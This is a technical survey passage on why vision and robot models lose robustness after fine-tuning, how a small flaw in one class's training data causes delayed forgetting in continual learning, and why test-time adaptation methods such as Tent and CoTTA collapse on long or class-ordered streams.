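The strongest models lost the most accuracy after fine-tuning. One vision transformer, trained on LAION-2B (a collection of two billion captioned web images) and then on ordinary ImageNet, averaged 61.5% across the eight variants before fine-tuning and lost 38.1 points. A model of the same design, trained only on ImageNet with image augmentation, started at about 42.7% and gained 1.3 points. The model with far less pretraining therefore finished roughly 20 points ahead.

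As with Pi0, the damage did not show up on the fine-tuning data. Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned the LAION-2B model on ImageNet's standard validation photographs. Its accuracy rose to 99.9% on those photographs but fell by 32.5 points on ImageNet-R and 32.0 points on sketches. The photographs resembled images the model had already trained on, so their style did not cause the drop. The size of the fine-tuning set mattered more, and smaller sets did more damage.

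Hwang and colleagues also compared three versions of CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions, and found that the versions pretrained on more images lost more points. The version trained on 100 million images lost 7.3 points, the one trained on 400 million lost 23.8, and the one trained on two billion lost 33.0. The models trained only on labelled images did not show such large drops.

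The size of the loss depends heavily on the training settings. With a different optimiser, AdamW, and a learning rate of 0.00001, the LAION-2B model lost 4.8 points instead of 38.1, though it and a similar model from OpenAI were still the two least robust of their size. Ruiz and colleagues cite ImageNet-RIB as evidence that fine-tuning erodes robustness in broadly pretrained models. They trained with AdamW at a peak learning rate of 0.000025, so the 4.8-point loss is probably the closer comparison, and it gives less reason to expect a total collapse from fine-tuning alone.

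Robot models also show signs of losing knowledge after one round of fine-tuning. In *Don't Blind Your VLA*, Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025) compared the robot model OpenVLA with the vision-language model it was built from. They showed both models scenes with several signs and asked where a named sign was. The original model located the right public-information sign 62% of the time, compared with 24% for the robot model. For weather symbols, the original model scored 62% and the robot model 32%. Both scored 69% on colours, which matter for handling objects. The robot model seems to have lost mainly the knowledge that its robot training didn't use.

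### Remedies

Some standard continual-learning methods also protect robustness. In tests by Hwang and colleagues, elastic weight consolidation, which restrains changes to important parameters, cut the LAION-2B model's robustness loss from 38.1 to 12.5 points. Learning without forgetting, which preserves the model's outputs, reduced it only to 33.9. For the model pretrained only on ImageNet, both methods increased the robustness gain from 1.3 points to about 3.

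Averaging parameters can help too. WiSE-FT, which takes a weighted average of the pretrained and fine-tuned parameters, reduced the LAION-2B model's loss to 21.6 points. A "model soup" that averaged the pretrained model with three fine-tuned versions reduced it to 17.9. The same method worked best for the ImageNet model, with a gain of 3.9.

Training only the last layer kept the loss to 2.0 points, but methods that change so little of the model also tend to learn the new data less well. Training few parameters does not guarantee a small loss either, as LoRA's inconsistent results show. LoRA limited the loss to 3.6 points for the LAION-2B model that had also trained on ImageNet, but increased it from 37.4 to 52.5 points for a LAION-2B version of CLIP that classified images by comparing them with text.

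For robots, Kachaev and colleagues add a second term to the training loss. While the model learns from demonstrations, the term keeps its internal image features close to those of a separate vision model that never changes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{action}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}.$$

The first term measures errors in the robot's actions, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ falls as the two sets of features become more similar. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this raised the success rate from 0.49 to 0.61 with unfamiliar objects and from 0.43 to 0.58 with altered object positions. It didn't help when the object moved partway through the task, and the success rate went from 0.23 to 0.20.

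Freezing the vision encoder to preserve its features reduced success to 0.05 or less in every test. The alignment term worked best on the middle layers, where the model combines images and text, and less well on the vision encoder. Ruiz and colleagues likewise found little drift in Pi0's vision encoder and more in the parts that follow it.

*MERGETUNE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for recovering lost knowledge after fine-tuning has finished. The main tests use CLIP, which can classify images of a new class if given the class's name. Fine-tuning CLIP with a common method, CoOp, raised accuracy on the classes used in training from 69.3% to 82.7% but lowered it on other classes from 74.2% to 63.2%. MERGETUNE then continues the training with two additional aims. The parameters should stay close to the original model's, and every mixture of the new and the fine-tuned parameters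 should still perform well on the training classes. This brought accuracy on the other classes back up to 74.0%, almost its original level, while accuracy on the training classes fell to 80.8%. Wang and colleagues also report that MERGETUNE is more accurate on shifted images than methods that simply average or combine the original and fine-tuned models.

Keeping the parameters close to their original values is a simple form of elastic weight consolidation that treats all parameters as equally important. Ideally, the formula would measure how much each change harms performance on the original training data, but CLIP's training data is not public, so Wang and colleagues use distance instead.

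All of these remedies come from experiments with a single round of fine-tuning, and most keep a model close to its original pretrained state or to another fixed model. That may not be enough for a continual learner, because much of the robustness Pi0 lost was on tasks it learned during the sequence, after its original parameters were set. A method for continual learning would also have to preserve the model as it was just after each task, or store some altered scenes and replay them with the ordinary ones.

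## Can a small flaw in one class's training data cause forgetting later?

The robot model Pi0 trained on clean scenes and failed on altered ones. A flaw in the training data can also make a learner fail on clean test images, and the failure may not show until several tasks later. *Out-of-distribution forgetting* (Guo, Chen and Yu, 2023) described and named this effect. In its main experiments, the flaw is a mark of a few pixels in the corner of one class's images, which a slightly faulty camera sensor could produce.

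### The patch experiment

Guo and colleagues divided the MNIST digits into ten tasks of one digit each. A network learns them in order from 0 to 9 and must choose among all the digits seen so far. Only the 3s have a flaw. In 90% of their roughly 6,000 training images, a square of four pixels in the bottom right corner has a constant value $\epsilon$. If $p$ stands for those four positions and $q$ for all the others, the flawed image $\hat{x}$ is

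$$\hat{x}[p]=\epsilon, \qquad \hat{x}[q]=x[q].$$

The value is 32 or 64, depending on the method, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The labels stay correct, and the other nine digits and the whole test set stay clean. The experimenters test the network on clean 3s just after it has learned them and again after it has learned the 9s.

One control is the same sequence without the patch, which measures how much the network would forget anyway. The other is joint training on all ten digits, including the patched 3s, which shows whether the patch would do the same harm in ordinary training.

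The clearest case is orthogonal weights modification (OWM), a regularization method that changes the network's weights only in directions orthogonal to the inputs of earlier tasks. Without the patch, accuracy on the 3s fell from 99.54% just after learning to 89.33% at the end. With the patch, it fell from 92.85% to 51.90%. The gap between the two runs grew from 7 points to 37, so about four fifths of the damage appeared after the network had finished training on the 3s. Guo and colleagues report that the same patch had a negligible effect in joint training.

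The network's accuracy on the other nine digits was almost the same with or without the patch. Final accuracy over all ten digits would therefore fall by less than four points, even though the network misses nearly half of the 3s.

The table gives accuracy on the affected class for several methods. All test images are clean, and "patch" refers to the training images.

| Dataset and method | Just learned, no patch | Just learned, patch | End, no patch | End, patch |
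|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, OWM | 99.54 | 92.85 | 89.33 | 51.90 |
| MNIST, iCaRL | 99.76 | 98.67 | 84.63 | 59.57 |
| MNIST, deep generative replay | 99.08 | 94.57 | 83.40 | 67.43 |
| MNIST, experience replay | 99.30 | 97.76 | 90.20 | 72.15 |
| CIFAR-10, OWM | 94.37 | 91.30 | 52.60 | 33.75 |
| CIFAR-10, iCaRL | 95.52 | 92.72 | 68.88 | 55.12 |
| CIFAR-10, experience replay | 95.41 | 95.14 | 54.84 | 46.84 |
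| CIFAR-10, GDumb | 96.40 | 93.18 | 74.38 | 65.95 |
| CIFAR-10, Dark Experience Replay++ | 97.34 | 96.76 | 85.20 | 80.82 |
| CIFAR-10, CN-DPM | 91.15 | 89.34 | 44.76 | 45.92 |

The flaw differed between methods on CIFAR-10, so those rows can't be used to rank them. The replay methods were tested with one white pixel on half of the class's images, and the others with a square of four white pixels on 90%. Some of the smaller drops are also uncertain. Experience replay and GDumb each lost about 8 points, but their results had standard deviations of 4 to 7 points over five runs. The drops were larger but noisier on CIFAR-100, with one class per task. iCaRL fell from 47.4% to 28.0% and experience replay from 23.5% to 5.5%.

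CN-DPM, a parameter-isolation method with a separate expert module for each task, is the only method in the table that the patch did not harm. But its accuracy on this class was only about 45% even without the patch, while Dark Experience Replay++ scored 81% with the patch. Results from one isolation method on one dataset are also weak evidence that isolation protects against the effect in general.

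### Why the damage comes late

Guo and colleagues suggest that the network learns to treat the patch as a sign of a 3, since no other digit has one. The continual-learning method then protects the features the network relied on, including those tied to the patch. The features needed to recognize a 3 without the patch get less protection, and training on later digits with similar shapes overwrites them.

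Two papers on forgetting in general make this plausible, though neither tests flawed data. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) analyses what happens to old features when a network trains on new classes. While it learns the 5s, the correct score for "3" is zero on every image. Take a simple case in which the score for "3" is $w\cdot\phi$, where $\phi$ is the list of features and $w$ their weights, and the loss is squared error. Each training step then changes the features by

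$$\Delta\phi = -\eta\,(w\cdot\phi)\,w,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Features that a 5 shares with a 3 get pushed away from "3". A feature that responds only to the patch escapes this pressure, because no later digit activates it. *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026) adds that weak features are easily overwritten when they share a direction with others, while strong ones tend to persist. The shape of a 3 could become such a weak feature if the patch does part of the work of recognising it.

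Guo and colleagues tested the explanation with a second kind of flaw, a faint pattern spread over the whole image and calculated from a network's gradients. It did even more damage than the patch, so the effect does not depend on a mark in one corner. Accuracy on clean 3s with OWM changed as follows.

| After learning digit | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training | 99.54 | 98.58 | 92.40 | 92.40 | 92.05 | 90.02 | 89.34 |
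| Flawed training | 94.28 | 88.62 | 50.64 | 41.21 | 37.91 | 24.80 | 22.78 |

The two largest drops came with the 5s (38 points) and the 8s (13 points). Guo and colleagues then trained a small network to separate clean 3s from flawed ones and fed it the other digits. The 5s and 8s overlapped more with the clean 3s than digits such as 7 did.

This is good evidence that the damage comes mainly from later classes that resemble the affected one. It is weaker evidence that the method protected the wrong features, because a 5 looks like a 3 with or without a flaw in the training data, and the cleanly trained network also lost 6 points when it learned the 5s. Testing the final network on flawed 3s as well as clean ones would be a more direct check. If the method had protected the wrong features, the network should still recognise the flawed 3s.

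Alternatively, the network may have recognized clean 3s poorly from the start, and the early test may have been too easy to reveal it. When the network has just learned the 3s, it chooses among only four digits, which don't include 5 or 8. In the CIFAR-10 version, the affected class is the second of ten, so the early test offers only two choices.

GDumb stores a balanced set of examples and trains a new network on that set alone whenever a test comes. Later training therefore has no old features to overwrite, yet the gap between flawed and clean training still grew from 3 points to 8. This result is noisy, but if it holds up, overwriting can't be the only cause of the growing gap.

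The success of joint training on all ten digits may not count against the rival explanation, because a joint learner also sees about 600 clean 3s alongside the 5s and 8s and can practise telling them apart. A sequential learner can do this only if it has a memory buffer, and when the buffer is a random sample, about nine in ten of the stored 3s carry the patch too. Under either explanation, the problem is that clean 3s rarely appear in training together with the digits that resemble them.

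### When keeping all the data is not enough

*Where is the Truth?* (Busch, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where keeping every old image doesn't solve the problem, which suggests that missing clean examples aren't the only cause. Its dataset, ConCon, has computer-generated pictures of four objects, and the correct answer is "yes" if a picture contains both a sphere and a small cube. Each of the three tasks also has a misleading cue. In the first task, every "yes" picture has a blue object and no "no" picture does. In the second, the cue is a metal object, and in the third, a large one.

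In the "strict" version, the cue from one task can appear in either answer of another. Write $g$ for the true rule, $c_1,c_2,c_3$ for the cues and $r$ for the rule the network learns. To answer all the training pictures correctly, $r$ must satisfy

$$g\wedge(c_1\vee c_2\vee c_3)\;\Rightarrow\; r\;\Rightarrow\; g\vee(c_1\wedge c_2\wedge c_3).$$

No misleading cue works in all three tasks, so the true rule is the easiest one that fits all of them. A ResNet-18 trained jointly on all three tasks scored 95.7% on pictures without misleading cues. When it learned the tasks in sequence but kept all the earlier data, it scored 72.6%. With a buffer of 100 images, experience replay scored 51.0%, about the same as guessing.

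The 72.6% is surprising because that network ended up with the same data as the joint learner. Its early reliance on blue objects seems to have made the true rule harder to find later. The effect depends on the model, though. A second model, which first extracts a list of each object's properties, scored 70.8% with joint training and 69.9% when it learned in sequence with all the data.

Joint training can also fail. In a "disjoint" version, where each cue appears only in its own task, the rule "blue, metal or large" fits all the training data, and joint training scored 50.0%. Experience replay remembered the earlier tasks almost perfectly but still scored only 50.1% on pictures without the cues. Busch and colleagues conclude that preventing forgetting can't help a learner that never found the true rule. Their networks learned the wrong rule from the start, whereas the network in the patch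 experiment could recognise clean 3s at first.

### How common must the flaw be?

The patch covers only a small part of each image. With OWM on MNIST, a one-pixel patch lowered final accuracy on the 3s to 56.3%, and a sixteen-pixel patch lowered it to 39.6%. Even a very dark patch, with a pixel value of 16, had a clear effect.

In the same experiment, final accuracy dropped only when a high share of the images had the patch. A few damaged files scattered through a class would therefore probably not cause this kind of forgetting. The danger is a flaw that comes from the source of the data and so marks most of one class and little else. Busch et al. imagine a biologist who asks colleagues for more animal pictures and receives huskies from someone whose photographs all have a watermark.

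### Visible corruption and wrong labels

More obvious flaws tend to cause damage immediately. Deng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Rehearsal in Continual Learning*, corrupted all the training images in one of five tasks with effects such as blur, rotation and swapped colours. The learner used replay and was told which task each test image came from.

| Dataset | Final accuracy, clean | Final accuracy, one task corrupted | Forgetting, clean | Forgetting, one task corrupted |
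|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-10 | 86.2 | 82.0 | 9.7 | 11.1 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 68.4 | 62.3 | 14.6 | 17.4 |
| Split TinyImageNet | 61.1 | 52.7 | 13.3 | 15.2 |

Forgetting, averaged over the four earlier tasks, rose by 1.4 to 2.8 points. If the whole increase fell on the corrupted task, that task's forgetting rose by about 6 to 11 points. Together with final accuracy, forgetting also shows when the damage occurred. With $T$ tasks, mean accuracy just after learning equals final accuracy plus $\frac{T-1}{T}$ times forgetting. For TinyImageNet, this gives 71.7% with clean data and 64.9% with one corrupted task. So 6.9 of the 8.4 points lost by the end, or about 80%, were already missing just after learning. That share was 73% for CIFAR-10 and 63% for CIFAR-100, but under 20% for the patch with OWM on MNIST. An ordinary test just after training would catch most of the harm from blur and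 rotation, but little of the harm from the patch.

Deng and colleagues propose training on the new task first and then separately replaying the earlier task that differs most from it, instead of mixing the two. With the corrupted TinyImageNet task, this cut forgetting from 15.2 points to 1.9, but final accuracy rose by only 2.4 points. Forgetting is measured from accuracy just after learning, which also fell, from 64.9% to 56.6%, so the learner had less to forget.

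*ErrorEraser* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which the first task had wrong labels and the later ones were clean. The learners forgot the first task faster than when its labels were correct. They also did worse on the later tasks, whereas the patch had harmed only its own class.

But in the same paper's larger comparison on CIFAR-10, with 50% label noise, forgetting rose from 10.4 to 25.9 for Dark Experience Replay++ and fell from 14.5 to 12.1 for elastic weight consolidation. Cao and colleagues call some of these low forgetting scores artificial, because the learner's accuracy was already poor when it first learned the task. Deng and colleagues also put wrong labels in the first two TinyImageNet tasks. As the share of wrong labels rose from 5% to 10% and then 20%, final accuracy fell from 57.4% to 53.9% and then 49.1%, while forgetting rose from 14.9 to 17.4 and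 then stayed there.

Flaws spread evenly over all the data seem to cause little extra forgetting. In *Continual learning for rotating machinery fault diagnosis*, Risca, Lourenço and Marreiros (2025) trained a system to detect damaged bearings from vibration signals in 18 successive operating conditions. They corrupted 20%, 30% and 40% of the data across all conditions, with stronger noise each time. Final accuracy was 87.67%, 87.51% and 86.35% respectively, and forgetting was 0.47, 0.29 and 0.51 points.

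These results don't contradict the patch experiment. The noise did not single out one class, so the system could not use it as a cue, and separate classifiers for different conditions gave the system some of the protection that parameter isolation provides. Risca and colleagues also report the same figures for their baseline as for the highest noise level, so it is unclear what an uncorrupted run would have scored.

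### Would a pretrained model make the same mistake?

The networks in the patch experiment were small by current standards. The MNIST network for OWM had a single hidden layer of 800 units, and the largest network for CIFAR was a ResNet-18. None of the later studies above repeats the experiment with a large pretrained model, so the evidence on whether the effect occurs in such models is indirect.

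*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) distinguishes between a network learning a misleading cue and its useful features getting worse. Feature extractors trained on clean data are less affected by such cues because they lead the final layers to use the useful features. A frozen backbone with clean pretraining should therefore be a safer starting point than an untrained network, though the classifier on top could still learn to rely on the misleading cue.

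Even a modest amount of clean training may change how a network treats a patch. In *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning*, Gu and Shi (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on eight clean groups of CIFAR-100 classes, then added four new groups, two of which had a magenta square on every image. They tested the network on those two groups with the square visible and with it blacked out. A network trained only on the new groups scored 62.8% with the square and 60.8% without, so it relied on the square slightly. The continual learner with Dark Experience Replay++ scored 60.1% with the square and 67.6% without, so the square lowered its accuracy. But this test covers only the groups just learned, and the patch experiment shows that problems can start later.

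*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* reports low forgetting for large robot models trained on ordinary data. Pi0's low forgetting did not carry over to altered scenes, so low forgetting on ordinary data is weak evidence that a pretrained model would withstand a flaw in one class's training data.

If an experimenter already suspects a particular mark, the paired test that Gu and Shi used would be an easy way to check whether it causes forgetting later. The experimenter would have to run the test after every later task and score each class separately.

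## Does a learner that keeps adapting during use stay reliable?

The learners described so far had stopped changing before testing, but some systems keep changing during use. In test-time adaptation, a trained classifier receives unlabelled inputs that differ from its training data and updates itself using its own predictions. *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Fink and colleagues, 2022) extended this idea to conditions that keep changing, as when a car drives out of sunshine into rain and then through a tunnel. The classes stay the same, and the model is not told when conditions change.

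### The usual protocol

Earlier tests reset the model for each type of image corruption, but Wang, Fink and colleagues removed the resets. In their setup, a model trained on clean images is tested on the fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions one after another, all at severity 5, usually in a fixed order that runs from Gaussian noise through blur and weather effects to JPEG compression. The images arrive in batches, often of 64, and the model must classify each batch as it arrives and can't revise its predictions later.

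A cycle is one pass through all fifteen corruptions. With all 50,000 validation images per corruption, a cycle has 750,000 images. Some 2026 papers use 5,000 images per corruption, so their cycle has 75,000.

### Entropy minimisation

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which keep each feature's values in a standard range. For a feature value $x$, such a layer computes

$$\bar{x}=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad x'=\gamma\bar{x}+\beta,$$

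where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and the scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ are learned parameters. Normally $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from the training data. Fog or noise changes the values of many features at once, so a cheap remedy is to recompute $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from each test batch. This alone raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on the ImageNet-C sequence from 18.0% to 31.5%, as Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) found in *RDumb*.

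Tent, a method from Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, adds learning. After recomputing the statistics, the network gives each class $c$ a probability $p_c$. Tent then measures the entropy of the prediction,

$$H(p)=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c,$$

which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same share. It changes $\gamma$ and $\beta$ slightly to lower the average entropy of the batch, and the next batch goes through the changed network. These parameters make up less than 1% of the total. The method relies on the fact that confident predictions are more often correct. On ImageNet-C, averaged over all severities, Tent had an error rate of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for recomputed statistics alone.

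Low entropy does not require correct answers, however. Take four images, one each of a cat, a dog, a cow and a horse:

| What the classifier predicts | Mean entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 for the right class, 0.1 for each of the others | 0.94 | 100% |
| 1 for the right class | 0 | 100% |
| 1 for "cat", whatever the image | 0 | 25% |

By this measure, answering "cat" every time scores as well as perfect classification and better than the first classifier, even though the first classifier makes no mistakes. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues knew that optimizing a single prediction has such a trivial solution. They expected to avoid it by adjusting shared parameters on whole batches.

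The gradient shows how a model can drift towards the trivial solution anyway. Let $z_i$ be the network's raw score for class $i$, before it converts the scores to probabilities. If a step of entropy minimisation could change the scores directly, it would change each one in proportion to

$$-\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_i}=p_i\,(\log p_i+H).$$

The step raises the score of any class with $p_i>e^{-H}$ and lowers the others. Suppose the model gives a blurred dog 0.5 for "cat", 0.3 for "dog" and 0.1 for each of the other two classes. Then $H\approx1.17$ and $e^{-H}\approx0.31$, so the score for "cat" goes up and the score for "dog" goes down. This makes the wrong answer more probable, and because every image shares the same $\gamma$ and $\beta$, the model may also become more likely to label the next images "cat".

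Ma, Li and Xiang (2025), in *Decoupled Entropy Minimization*, observed this bias in a vision transformer, which after adaptation predicted some classes far too often even though the test had equally many images of each. They also point out that the gradient shrinks to zero as the top probability approaches 1, so it does almost nothing to help a collapsed model recover. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, recorded a complete collapse. Their ResNet-50 adapted well to Gaussian noise at severity 3, but at severity 5 it drifted towards putting every image in the same class.

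A model can improve before it collapses. Press and colleagues reproduced this pattern with two classes of points on a plane. With moderate noise, entropy minimisation found a good solution and stayed there. When the noise was stronger and nearly at right angles to the difference between the classes, accuracy rose at first and then fell. The model reached the good solution but then moved on to separating the points by their noise, which allowed more confident predictions.

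On CIFAR-100-C, the problem appeared within a single cycle. Wang, Fink and colleagues measured an error rate of 37.2% for Tent on the first corruption and 90.4% on the last. Without adaptation, the error rate on the last corruption was 41.2%.

### A slowly averaged teacher

Wang, Fink and colleagues instead proposed CoTTA, which keeps two copies of the network, a student that learns quickly and a teacher that changes slowly. It processes each batch as follows.

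1. The teacher predicts class probabilities $q_c$. Where the original model has low confidence, the teacher averages its predictions over several randomly altered copies of the image.
2. The student takes a training step that lowers $-\sum_c q_c\log p_c$, which brings its own probabilities $p_c$ closer to the teacher's.
3. The teacher's parameters move slightly towards the student's, $\theta'\leftarrow\alpha\theta'+(1-\alpha)\theta$, with $\alpha$ typically 0.999.
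4. A small random share of the student's parameters, 1% in the CIFAR experiments, goes back to its original values.

The system uses the teacher's predictions as its answers. On CIFAR-10-C, Tent had an average error of 20.7%. The teacher and student alone reduced this to 18.3%, adding the altered copies reduced it to 17.4%, and adding the return to original values reduced it to 16.2%. On CIFAR-100-C, CoTTA's error fell from 40.1% at the start of the cycle to 33.5% at the end.

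Wang, Fink and colleagues also ran a longer test that cycled ten times through street scenes in fog, at night, in rain and in snow. The model had to label every pixel, and the score measures how well its regions overlap the true ones. CoTTA's score in fog was 70.9 in the first round and 70.8 in the last, while Tent's fell from 69.0 to 61.8. But the test had only 16,000 images, which a camera taking ten pictures a second would produce in under half an hour.

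### RDumb and a stream ten times longer

Press and colleagues suspected that the usual sequence of corruptions was too short to show whether a method would eventually collapse, which they defined as becoming less accurate than the same pretrained model without adaptation. The corruptions also vary greatly in difficulty, so a drop in accuracy could mean either that the model is failing or that the current corruption is harder.

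Press and colleagues' benchmark, Continually Changing Corruptions, has 7.5 million images per run, ten times as many as the full ImageNet-C sequence. Each image has two corruptions. Over successive images, one fades out in small steps while the other grows, much as fog might turn to rain. To hold the difficulty steady, they tested a fixed ResNet-50 on 463 million corrupted images and chose combinations that kept its accuracy near a target of 34% (Easy), 17% (Medium) or 2% (Hard). Each difficulty level combines three speeds of change with three orders of corruptions, for a total of 27 runs.

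They also added a deliberately simple baseline, RDumb, which adapts by entropy minimisation but resets to the pretrained parameters every 1,000 batches. RDumb uses the loss of an existing method, ETA, which skips uncertain predictions and those that resemble the average of earlier ones. EATA is ETA with a penalty for changing important parameters, similar to elastic weight consolidation. The table gives average accuracy for a ResNet-50.

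| Method | Usual sequence | Long, Easy | Long, Medium | Long, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Recomputed batch statistics only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

CoTTA and ETA look like clear successes on the usual, shorter sequence, and RPL also passed it. On the long sequence, CoTTA, RPL, SLR and CPL did worse than the unadapted model at all three difficulty levels, and ETA did worse at Medium and Hard.

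EATA was the only earlier learning method to avoid collapse with this network, but it failed with others. With a vision transformer, it scored 44.4% on the usual sequence, compared with 40.1% without adaptation, but 38.5% on the long Medium runs, compared with 42.0% without adaptation. RDumb was more reliable across networks, but with the Swin transformer it scored 8.0% on the Hard runs, compared with 9.3% without adaptation.

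Resetting sacrifices little accuracy because the model adapts again quickly. ETA's accuracy on a new corruption peaked after about 12,500 images, or 200 batches, and then slowly declined. The reset interval also made little difference on held-out corruptions, where accuracy was 46.0% with a reset every 500 batches, 46.7% with 1,000 and 46.4% with 2,000.

### Do newer methods last longer?

Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, explain why a slow teacher only delays the trouble. After $n$ batches, the teacher's parameters are

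$$\theta'_n=\alpha^n\theta_0+(1-\alpha)\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha^{n-i}\theta_i,$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the original parameters and $\theta_i$ for the student's after batch $i$. With $\alpha=0.999$, the original parameters contribute 37% directly after 1,000 batches and less than 0.01% after 10,000. By then, the teacher is almost entirely an average of past students, including whatever errors they learned.

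To fix this, Sójka and colleagues set $\alpha=1$, so the teacher never changes. The student can still improve because the two networks receive differently altered versions of each image. They made this change to CoTTA, AdaContrast, PETAL and RoTTA, which comes from *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios* (2023). They tested each method on twenty cycles of ImageNet-C and on Continually Changing Corruptions.

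| Method | Twenty cycles, averaged teacher | Twenty cycles, fixed teacher | Continually changing, averaged teacher | Continually changing, fixed teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTTA | 52.8 | 35.4 | 8.3 | 26.3 |
| AdaContrast | 18.8 | 40.4 | 2.4 | 23.6 |
| RoTTA | 13.2 | 32.9 | 1.1 | 21.7 |
| PETAL | 36.8 | 32.3 | 13.1 | 16.3 |

Without adaptation, the same network scored 18.0% on the twenty cycles and 16.8% on the changing stream. All four averaged-teacher methods scored lower than the unadapted network on the changing stream, and fixing the teacher raised three of them above it. But recomputing batch statistics, which involves no learning, scored 27.3%, higher than any of the fixed-teacher versions. RDumb scored 37.0%. So a fixed teacher prevents most of the damage, but these results don't show that the learning is worthwhile on this stream.

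CoTTA's results also show that repeating a short stream is a poor substitute for a long one. CoTTA had the best score of any method on the twenty cycles, 52.8%, but collapsed on the changing stream. The repeated test may help a model by letting it adapt to the same images twenty times. CoTTA's score also depended heavily on its settings, falling to 3.8% with batches of 10 images instead of 64, and to 4.1% with a learning rate ten times higher. Someone using the system would have no labels for tuning these settings.

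Other recent methods try to control when past adaptation influences the model. Yang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Faster and Remember More*, save checkpoints at intervals. Their method treats a sudden rise in the mismatch between student and teacher features as a sign of new conditions, and then merges the student with the saved checkpoints whose predictions differ most from the student's. This suits the usual sequence, where corruptions change abruptly, but a gradual change from fog to rain might never cause a sudden rise.

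Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Correction Helps*, leave the network frozen and keep running statistics on the features of each class instead. For each image, their method, GAIN, uses these statistics to propose new class probabilities $q_c$ and combines them with the network's own probabilities $s_c$:

$$p_c\propto s_c^{\,1-\lambda}\,q_c^{\,\lambda}.$$

GAIN sets $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, according to how much the correction is likely to help. It still learns from its own predictions, but errors can distort only the statistics, not the network.

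In one cycle with a vision transformer, GAIN averaged 61.9% accuracy, compared with 44.2% for the frozen network, 49.0% for Tent and 45.2% for CoTTA. Zhang and colleagues also measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. This error was 5.4 points for the frozen network, 6.0 for GAIN and 12.8 for Tent, so Tent made the model more accurate but made its confidence less trustworthy.

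Over ten cycles, GAIN's accuracy rose slightly, to about 62.5%. DPCore, a 2025 method that scored 60.1% in a single cycle, declined, and AEA, also from 2025, eventually collapsed. AEA was already weak on snow in the first cycle, scoring 11.4% where the frozen network scored 50.1%, even though it averaged 54.7% overall. GAIN's stability is encouraging, but repeating the same sequence ten times is a weaker test than a long stream of new combinations.

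### Streams ordered by class

In all these tests, the classes arrive in random order, but in real streams they rarely do. A car's camera on a motorway may record little but other cars for an hour. *NOTE* (Gong, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) rearranged the test images so that those of the same class tended to arrive together, without changing the images or their corruptions. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10-C, so lower is better.

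| Method | Random order | Ordered by class |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 42.3 | 42.3 |
| Recomputed batch statistics only | 21.6 | 73.4 |
| Tent | 18.8 | 76.4 |
| CoTTA | 17.8 | 75.5 |
| NOTE | 20.1 | 21.1 |

Most of the damage comes from the batch statistics. For example, if a feature is about 10 for cats and 0 for dogs, a batch with equally many of each has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5, so normalisation turns cats into +1 and dogs into −1. If a batch instead contains only cats, half with a value of 9 and half with 11, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 1. The cats with a value of 9 then become −1, the same value dogs had in the mixed batch. Normalisation has removed the difference between the classes and magnified a trivial difference between cats.

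Resetting the model, as RDumb does, would not solve this, because the error arises within a single batch. Entropy minimisation adds to the error. When nearly every image in a batch is a cat, predicting "cat" for all of them is nearly always correct, so the model learns to favour that prediction.

NOTE keeps the normalisation statistics from training and corrects them for an image only when that image differs strongly from them. It also stores 64 test images, sampled from the whole stream so far and balanced by predicted class, and learns from those instead of the latest batch. NOTE works only with models that had its normalisation layers during their original training. RoTTA also addresses streams in which images arrive ordered by class, but uses statistics that change slowly over many batches. It scored only 1.1% on Continually Changing Corruptions, so coping with ordered classes doesn't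 ensure stability over a long stream.

A stream can also be imbalanced overall, with some classes common throughout, which is a separate problem from imbalance in the training data. Niu and colleagues explain that an imbalanced stream biases batch statistics towards the common classes. They prefer networks with group or layer normalisation, which compute normalisation statistics separately for each image. These networks were more stable but could still collapse under entropy minimisation. Niu and colleagues' method, SAR, therefore skips images with high entropy and resets the model when average entropy falls low enough to suggest collapse.

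Gong and colleagues found the same failures in recorded data. On driving images with artificial rain, the error rate was 12.3% without adaptation, 39.6% with Tent, 35.4% with CoTTA and 10.9% with NOTE. Tent and CoTTA also did worse than no adaptation on two sets of sensor recordings of people's daily activities.

### How this differs from learning new classes

A model that adapts during use receives no labels and has no new classes to learn, and it mainly risks forgetting what it knew before deployment. Restoring a saved copy of the original model recovers that knowledge at once, which is why RDumb works. A class-incremental learner receives correct labels and must add new classes to those it knows, so returning it to its starting parameters would erase every class it had learned. It could return to the checkpoint from its latest task, but it may already have forgotten earlier tasks by then.

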